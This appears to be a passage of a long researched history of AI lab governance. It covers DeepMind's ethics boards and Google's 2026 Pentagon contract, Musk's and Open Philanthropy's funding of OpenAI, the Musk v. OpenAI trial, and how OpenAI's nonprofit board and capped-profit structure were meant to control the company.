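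The same month brought a much more public failure. Google had announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times in 2019 to discuss questions such as military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that the council lasted barely more than a week. Critics objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her comments about transgender people and the foundation's scepticism about climate change. Another member ran a drone company, which revived an old argument inside Google about military contracts.

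Mallaby stresses the role of social media critics in ending the council. Google's own staff probably mattered more, since thousands of them signed a petition against James, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

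This was awkward for DeepMind's founders. The council had no power to block anything, yet the choice of its eight members still caused a revolt. The members of a board with votes over AGI would have faced far more scrutiny. Google's managers could reasonably conclude that outside directors would bring trouble. But Google had picked the council's members itself and then announced them, and a council chosen through a process that staff and the public trusted might have survived.

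### What DeepMind got instead

In October 2017, DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study how AI affects people. The unit's independent advisers, who included Nick Bostrom, were to give "oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program", in a passage that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes. This referred to the unit's own research, and the advisers had no authority over what DeepMind built or what Google did with it.

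DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee had more practical effect. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and cites it as evidence that such bodies matter. The committee could influence the terms on which DeepMind released a scientific tool, but as a company committee it could not overrule DeepMind's owner.

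Google then removed the boundary that the founders had tried to strengthen. In April 2023, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The stated aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which later built Google's main family of models, Gemini. The 2014 ban had covered technology "coming out of DeepMind", and a unit with that name now produced most of Google's advanced AI.

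Google was selling cloud computing to armed forces at the same time. In May 2024, around 200 employees, about five per cent of Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* reported. The letter linked to reporting on Google's contract with the Israeli military.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed two bans from its AI principles, which it had published in 2018 after protests by employees. The bans had covered weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He later said in an interview that nothing had changed about the company's principles, a claim that Turner regards as impossible to reconcile with the post.

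### "Real trust" and the Pentagon contract

Hassabis and Suleyman both now regard the years of negotiation as futile. In Mallaby's book, Hassabis says he first wanted safety arrangements that were "trustless", meaning they would work even if the parties did not trust each other. He then put his energy into "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up. He says a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Suleyman likewise thinks personal influence achieves more than formal structures.

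There is a good argument for this view. A 3-3-3 board would have governed only DeepMind, and Google could have left DeepMind to its experiments and built its chatbots at Google Brain. By staying on good terms with Pichai, Hassabis came to run both groups from 2023, which gave him more say over Google's AI than the board would have had. OpenAI's nonprofit board failed to remove Altman permanently that November, which also suggests that directors with full legal power can lose.

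Turner replies in his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board. That person also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a self-image that depends on his job, and outsiders see even less of what he does than of what a board does. Turner adds that Hassabis adopted the philosophy of trust only after Pichai refused him the alternative. That is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the philosophy wrong.

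The best evidence comes from 2026. In January the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. Inside Google, Turner helped collect about 250 signatures on a petition to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and spent his holiday drafting 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules.

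Turner's draft addressed what had gone wrong in 2015. It proposed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. Managers who overruled the body would have had to say so in a yearly report to all AI employees. They could have dissolved it only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found that they had not fixed. On 1 April Turner sent the draft to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him to their subordinates and never gave him an answer.

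News of Google's contract came out on 27 April. The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. It contains language against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful uses. Turner notes that the clause uses the words "should not" and is not binding, and he considers the terms weaker than those OpenAI had accepted. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse such work. Turner says that Google never announced the deal internally. He left on 9 June.

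In a comment quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract "the litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust. The bet failed, if the standard is whether an arrangement holds when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of the sale, and by 2026 he held the most senior AI job in the company. He may have objected in private, and Turner allows that his presence may have averted something worse, but no binding limit resulted.

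Some points count in Hassabis's favour. The government had just punished Anthropic for refusing, and it would have put the same pressure on a company with a 3-3-3 board. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so internal checks sometimes work. Hassabis wanted his seat mainly for decisions about AGI, and a contract for existing models does not show how he would fare in those decisions. But the contract is the nearest case so far, and a decision about AGI would involve more money and probably more pressure from governments.

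Nobody can know how the 3-3-3 board would have voted. Its three outsiders and three DeepMind members could have outvoted Alphabet if they had agreed, but they might well have split or given way. They would at least have had to record a decision, and people would have known whom to hold responsible. Under the arrangement Hassabis came to prefer, even his employees cannot tell whether he fought the contract.

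Personal influence also ends when the person moves. Suleyman stopped running his part of DeepMind in 2019 and joined Microsoft in 2024. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He told staff that this would leave him free to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of the unit, is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Employees see this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

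Dean announced the same day that he was leaving to start his own company. Turner welcomed the decision but found no public evidence that the Pentagon contract had prompted it. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned explicitly over military work, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

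In July 2026 Hassabis again proposed a formal structure, this time a standards body within the US government that would test the most advanced models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the labs. At first, the labs would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

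## What influence did donations buy at OpenAI?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity and depended on gifts until 2019, so its backers had a chance to set terms earlier than DeepMind's founders, who began bargaining over control only after selling their company. Elon Musk gave about $38 million and co-chaired the board, then left in February 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board from 2017 to 2021. Both donors got regular access to OpenAI's leaders and a vote on its board, but neither could decide what OpenAI became. In May 2026 a court ruled that Musk had sued too late and dismissed his claim that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose of his donations.

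### How OpenAI began

The idea for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Two hours later Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit and is reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, on the website Tech Emails.

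Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He wanted to start with seven to ten people, and he named five who would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and Altman proposed giving him this say nearly two years before the foundation's grant. Altman also suggested that Musk visit about once a month, and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

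Musk agreed to OpenAI's mission and form of oversight, which Altman had proposed, two months before DeepMind's ethics board met in August 2015. This counts against the claim in Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind that Musk used what he learned at that meeting to found OpenAI. Musk already thought Google should have a rival, but the meeting may have made him more determined, since he left it thinking the ethics board was worthless and was offering large sums by November.

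That November, Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in response to his lawsuit. Musk also told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

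Most of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI never arrived. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had raised less than 45 million dollars from Musk and more than 90 million from other donors, a total of about 135 million, or less than a seventh of the pledge. Musk testified that he had given 38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to *Live updates*, notes from the trial by the Bay Area television station KTVU. He conceded that his 2023 tweet claiming 100 million was mistaken. He had also paid rent on OpenAI's offices and given Teslas to Altman and others.

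### Musk's bid for control

Altman had asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails. Musk's quarterly gifts of $5 million matched that rate. In another email about donations, Musk told Altman he was wary of paying for something that went in "the wrong direction". He seems to have relied on his board seat to prevent this, since no witness for OpenAI recalled him attaching a condition to a gift.

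The arrangement broke down over the cost of computing. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led research, told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. He thought AGI could be built with less than 10 billion dollars of hardware, but OpenAI's leaders did not believe donors would give billions. By the end of the summer Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a company that could take investment, but could not agree on who would run it.

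By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. But in an email on 13 September, he wrote that although he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

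Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. Then, on 20 September, they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to prevent that kind of dictatorship. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Without that commitment, he wrote, he was a fool paying for their start-up.

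The threat was weaker than it sounded, because Musk had already stopped his quarterly gifts in May, according to OpenAI's lawyers. The founders did agree to continue as a nonprofit, and Musk testified that he kept contributing because of this commitment. If so, his money delayed the change of structure. He did not get the company he had asked for, and OpenAI still needed far more money than he was giving.

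In January 2018 Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, advised him that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and fund its work from Tesla's revenue. He estimated that DeepMind had spent about 250 million dollars in 2016, excluding computing. OpenAI says that Musk's version of the plan included an immediate budget of a billion dollars, as much as the founders had pledged in 2015. But the staff did not want to work for Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk meant to pursue AGI there in secret, inside a company with a different mission.

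Musk resigned the next month. At his farewell meeting Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, told him that racing to build AGI sounded reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy with a message telling him never to stop being "a jackass for safety", and he testified that it came from Dario Amodei. Brockman recalled Musk saying he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most. Achiam and Brockman were both testifying for a company in which they have large stakes. Still, Musk's own emails from that winter are about Google's lead and hardly mention safety, although he originally got involved because he feared unsafe AI.

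Musk kept some access after he left. OpenAI's lawyer read out an email in which Musk asked an ally to remain active inside OpenAI to "keep info flowing". Shivon Zilis, who had acted as a go-between for Musk and the founders, joined the board in 2020. Brockman testified that he learned of her romantic relationship with Musk from news reports after she had twins, and that she had not disclosed it. She left the board when Musk started his own AI company.

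By then Musk had long since given up on OpenAI. In December 2018 he told the founders that it had no chance of being relevant compared with Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI did need billions, but the founders raised the money without him.

### Open Philanthropy's offer

Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017, about two months before Musk's quarterly gifts stopped. OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a bigger proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as OpenAI liked, and Karnofsky would join the board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week.

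Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it made the grant because it wanted to be close to any company or nonprofit lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world profoundly. The lab also had to be advancing the field and employing top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, and Google already owned DeepMind. The foundation expected that safety research at a leading lab would make the subject more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to work on it. It also hoped to learn how the field worked and to have a voice if transformative AI seemed near.

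The foundation's main bet was on timing. It thought that if such AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would fairly probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", with more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was a good forecast, made more than five years before ChatGPT. Within a year of it, Musk, who knew OpenAI much better, was predicting that OpenAI would fail.

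Open Philanthropy also admitted a disagreement with OpenAI, which had stressed at its launch that AI should be distributed as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might reduce the danger, but might also increase it if, for example, some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. It believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its view, but expected to disagree with OpenAI's leaders again.

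Karnofsky had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Two of its researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties would have helped him learn what was going on inside the lab, but they also meant that in overseeing OpenAI's safety work he would be judging the work of friends and family. The foundation disclosed all this, but its staff had drawn on their technical advisers when they chose OpenAI, and OpenAI reviewed the foundation's explanation of that choice before the foundation published it.

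The 30 million dollars was a large gift by the standards of AI safety but small compared with the investments OpenAI soon received. Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in 2019, 2 billion in 2021 and 10 billion in 2023, a total of 13 billion according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

| Compared with | Amount in dollars | The grant as a share of it |
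|---|---|---|
| Musk's gifts | 38 million | 79% |
| All donations, by OpenAI's count | about 135 million | about 22% |
| The pledge of 2015 | 1 billion | 3% |
| Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | 1 billion | 3% |
| Microsoft's investments, 2019 to 2023 | 13 billion | 0.2% |

### What Karnofsky's seat changed

The foundation planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. The foundation's page on the grant contains no answers to these questions, so outsiders have had to rely mostly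 on later remarks by Karnofsky and people around him.

OpenAI's leaders had accepted the argument for being less open more than a year before Karnofsky joined the board. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AGI came closer. He was responding to an essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, that a critic had sent to Musk and that Open Philanthropy later listed among the sources for its grant. So Karnofsky did not introduce the idea, although OpenAI's charter, which expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published, came out in April 2018, a year after he joined. He did not bring safety research to OpenAI either, since Amodei and Christiano were working there before the grant.

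The clearest sign that Karnofsky pushed back concerns OpenAI's structure. On 22 September 2017, two days after Musk ended the talks, Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, the planned move to a for-profit had "irked" Karnofsky, who had possibly offered a much larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned 100 million dollars. The report is second-hand, and Altman had some reason to tell Musk that other donors were interested. If it is accurate, Karnofsky was trying to use money to keep OpenAI a charity, and offered a tenth of what Microsoft would invest two years later. He was one of eight directors when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019.

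One person on the funder's side later reread the correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky. According to this person, Karnofsky kept raising safety and governance on the board and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The same person said it was hard to prove what any director had changed, and was unsure how much could legally be disclosed. According to another second-hand report, a researcher at the foundation believed that the board seat had led to good changes but could not describe them because of a non-disclosure agreement. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

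Critics of the grant worry that it made OpenAI faster, whether or not it also made it safer. They argue that frontier research depends partly on luck, so a lab that can afford more failed experiments is more likely to produce a result that impresses the next investor. Someone on the funder's side answered that OpenAI did not need the money. Altman's attitude had been that the foundation was welcome to join in, but "no worries if not". Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised money from investors sooner, or its other donors would have given more.

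This account has some support. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. But the account fits the time of the negotiations better than the months that followed. Once Musk's quarterly gifts stopped, the foundation's 10 million dollars a year replaced half of what OpenAI had lost. Sutskever's hardware plan of July 2017 would have cost at most 18 million dollars over the next year, and the grant could have paid for more than half of it. The grant probably helped OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, though there is little reason to think the lab would have failed without it.

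If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, as this defence claims, the foundation could not have gained much by threatening to withdraw it. The foundation had said it was comfortable making the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of income. Its influence therefore depended on Karnofsky's vote and his ability to persuade others.

Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and called this bad, but not the only consideration. He said that OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the lab's record from the grant, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in the lab's early decisions. Those are reasonable points, but he did not name a decision that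 went differently because he was there.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had left OpenAI with her brother and several colleagues to launch Anthropic, a competing lab, so the relationships that had brought him close to OpenAI in 2017 had become a conflict of interest.

OpenAI announced in September 2021 that Helen Toner had joined its board. She had worked at Open Philanthropy under Karnofsky, who reportedly suggested her. By then she was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose creation Open Philanthropy had largely funded. The foundation's three-year grant to OpenAI had ended, and Karnofsky later described the arrangement as a seat "for a few years", so Toner joined as an independent director whom the people worried about AI knew and trusted, rather than as the representative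 of a current donor.

In this respect the grant achieved more than its terms required. Toner, whose concerns were similar to the foundation's, still had a board vote after its funding had stopped, and she voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The 30 million dollars had not paid for that vote directly, but the vote came from relationships the foundation had built in OpenAI's early years, which is roughly what the foundation had said it was paying for.

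### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had given up his vote, so his only recourse was to sue, which he did in 2024. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had accepted his money for a charity and then moved its staff and intellectual property into a company that made them rich. The jury had to consider claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, the for-profit company dismantled, and as much as 150 billion dollars from the defendants, nearly 4,000 times what he had given.

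Musk admitted he had not opposed a for-profit arm in principle, but told the jury "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not broken the trust, because the nonprofit was still in charge. In his view, the looting happened in 2023, with the $10 billion deal.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had come without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce. Sam Teller, his former chief of staff, testified that he had never heard of any conditions. The defence also argued that the for-profit company had served the charity well. John Coates, a Harvard law professor and expert witness for OpenAI, testified that the nonprofit had turned 60 million dollars into 200 billion.

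On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before 2021, as The American Bazaar reported, and the law gave Musk at most three years to sue. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that it also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to poach its staff, or the claim against Microsoft.

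Musk's closeness to OpenAI probably hurt his lawsuit against it. He had taken part in the for-profit talks of 2017, and in March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the announcement of the capped-profit company. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. A donor who knew less could more plausibly have said that he discovered the change late. In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that OpenAI's reported $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", but he waited more than a year to sue.

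Another donor might do better by suing promptly, and would do better still by attaching written conditions to the gift. Without such conditions, a donor probably cannot enforce a charity's purpose, because American law leaves this mainly to state attorneys general. Two of them oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, as its lawyer reminded the jury. Open Philanthropy would have had similar difficulty in court, because it too gave its money for general support.

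Musk complained that the court had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and promised to take the case to the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely reopen questions of fact, such as when he sued and what he knew by then. The judge also said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said losing parties can appeal against such findings only in very rare circumstances.

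## How was OpenAI's nonprofit board meant to control the company?

On paper, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more power over the lab than any donor gained by giving money, and more than DeepMind's founders ever asked Google for. They controlled every company under the nonprofit, and investors had no votes. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, remove other directors and decide when OpenAI had built AGI. That decision would end Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newest technology. But the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the lab was doing, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers.

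### A duty to humanity

OpenAI wrote in its Charter of April 2018 that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. The directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. Humanity could do neither, so OpenAI's directors had to decide for themselves what it needed. State attorneys general could intervene, as they can with any charity, but otherwise the board was "answerable only to itself", as The Economist put it in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

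The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else to achieve this. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, to avoid a final race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

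To keep the promise, OpenAI's leaders would have had to conclude that a rival was ahead, had a better than 50 per cent chance of success and shared their values. They had founded OpenAI because they did not want Google to build AGI first, so they were unlikely to decide that Google shared their values. The Charter did not specify who would make this judgement, so the board had to make it. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would achieve too little.

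*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in early 2023, still cited the promise as part of what kept the lab's incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. That month, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. This differs from the Charter's theory of safety, under which the labs would unite behind whichever careful project was closest to AGI.

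### A company whose investors had no votes

By 2018 donations could not pay for the work. Altman testified that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million that year and got just under $50 million (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Computing costs were also rising fast. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

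In March 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money without directing it. The charity was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners all agreed that the duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019).

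The structure grew more complicated as more money came in. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, sets out the chain as it stood in September 2025, a month before OpenAI restructured:

1. The board of directors governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity.
2. The charity owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, a management company.
3. OpenAI GP LLC controlled the for-profit side, including OpenAI Global, LLC, which was by then the capped-profit company.
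4. A holding company pooled the stakes of the charity, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global.
5. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

The board controlled the company through the charity and its management company. The holding company and Microsoft had claims on the profits, but investors had no voting rights over management (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft could therefore invest 13 billion dollars without gaining a board seat. OpenAI Global's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a vehicle for employees' stakes, included a similar warning that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash.

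OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the company at a time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict, for instance over payouts. These rules did not cover investments in other companies. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so he counted towards the majority without a stake, but he and Greg Brockman had both invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company with no product on the market. Shivon Zilis testified that a possible deal between Helion and OpenAI had alarmed her. Altman said that he recuses himself from such deals.

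According to The Economist, Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board could therefore have voted to cut off OpenAI's largest investor from its most valuable technology, removing the commercial motive when the danger was greatest.

The board's power to end Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI was probably weaker than it looked. Crouse reports that OpenAI and Microsoft may have defined AGI in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits. If so, the directors could not have ended the licence merely because a system alarmed them. Declaring AGI would also have meant acting against Microsoft while OpenAI was using its computers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that a declaration of AGI needs verification under the 2025 deal.

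### Who gets what under the cap

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion. If the profits due on that stake came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

| Value of the stake, in dollars | To the investor | To the charity |
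|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 500 million | nothing |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | nothing |
| 5 billion | 1 billion | 4 billion |

The charity's second source of income was a capped stake of its own, which it received in 2019 in exchange for its assets. But its claim on an investor's surplus began only after that investor had made a hundredfold return. OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed its investors and employees, so it expected the cap to limit their returns in that case.

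A later rule change weakened the cap, which The Economist reported would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If those rises compound, the investor's limit would pass 2 billion dollars after four rises and 5 billion after nine, in 2033. From then on, the same 5 billion dollar stake would yield nothing for the charity.

OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it capped returns to remove the incentive to chase value without bound and risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The cap could remove this incentive only for people close to their limit. An investor who had made 20 times their money under a cap of 100 times would still want growth as much as any other shareholder. So for most of the company's life, it was the board's job to resist commercial pressure.

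### How many votes to dismiss the chief executive?

OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 set the rules for using the board's power. They are attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator. The directors were also the charity's "members", who could elect and remove directors. A majority of members could remove a director for any reason, in writing, without a meeting or notice. The board could dismiss the chief executive only at a meeting, with 48 hours' notice to every director, or with the written consent of all directors.

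Together, these provisions allowed a majority of directors to act in secret. They could first sign a paper removing the chief executive and his allies from the board. The remaining directors, now the whole board, could then all sign a second paper dismissing him as chief executive. The 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, so OpenAI must have amended them before it had nine, and it may have changed other rules too. But in November 2023 The Economist still described a majority as able to add or remove directors.

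It was not always clear who the directors were. The day after the dismissal, Loeber pieced together the board's history from archived web pages and tax filings. He found that OpenAI had announced Zilis as a director in March 2019, but its tax filing for that year listed Sue Yoon, who worked on robotics, instead. The table follows his chronology.

| Date | Founders | Other directors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
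| February 2018 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Karnofsky | 4 |
| March 2019 | The same three | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, and Zilis or Yoon | 8 |
| Start of 2022 | The same three | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 9 |
| From July 2023 | The same three | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 6 |

Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur, and Will Hurd is a former congressman and CIA officer. With nine directors, dismissing Altman required five votes, so the six directors from outside the founding group could have done it without any founder's support.

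Three of those six left in 2023. Reid Hoffman stepped down in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments, although a commenter on Loeber's chronology, pointing to Semafor's reporting, says that Altman forced him out. Zilis resigned in March, and Hurd resigned in July to run for president. That left six directors, so a majority required four votes, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could no longer dismiss Altman unless a founder joined them.

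In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever sided with three other directors against Altman, giving them exactly the four votes they needed on a board of six. If the three directors who had left the board had stayed, it would have had nine members and the four would have been one vote short. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed. Four is also a majority of seven, so one extra vote would not have blocked the dismissal, though an extra director might have persuaded the others. To defeat the same four votes, two of the three would have had to stay and back Altman.

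Electing a new director also took a majority of the directors, so a board split three against three could not fill a vacancy. According to the same commenter, who cites the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, this kind of stalemate explains why nobody replaced the three who left. Whichever side won a fourth vote could remove its opponents and fill the empty seats with people it trusted, taking control of a board that was meant to provide steady oversight of AGI.

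The chief executive also had some influence over who supervised him, although under the bylaws this was not his personal decision. Altman testified that he had kept Zilis on the board to stay on friendly terms with Musk, and that after he learned in 2022 about her children with Musk, keeping her was "a close call for me personally".

### What the directors were not told

The 2016 bylaws left out a rule Altman had suggested to Musk, which would have required OpenAI to get the board's consent before releasing dangerous technology. Members could vote on mergers, on selling the charity's assets and on dissolving it, but OpenAI did not have to tell them about new models.

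Directors had the right to inspect books and records, but a director has to suspect something before she knows which records to ask for, and the bylaws protected directors who relied in good faith on what the officers told them. Once revenue reached $2 million a year, OpenAI also had to have an audit committee with no staff on it, but the bylaws did not require anything similar for safety.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. In a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, she said she had not been surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

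Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She now works for Musk's company Neuralink, so she is hardly neutral about OpenAI. But she sent Altman a kind message after the board dismissed him, and her account agrees with that of Toner, who voted for the dismissal.

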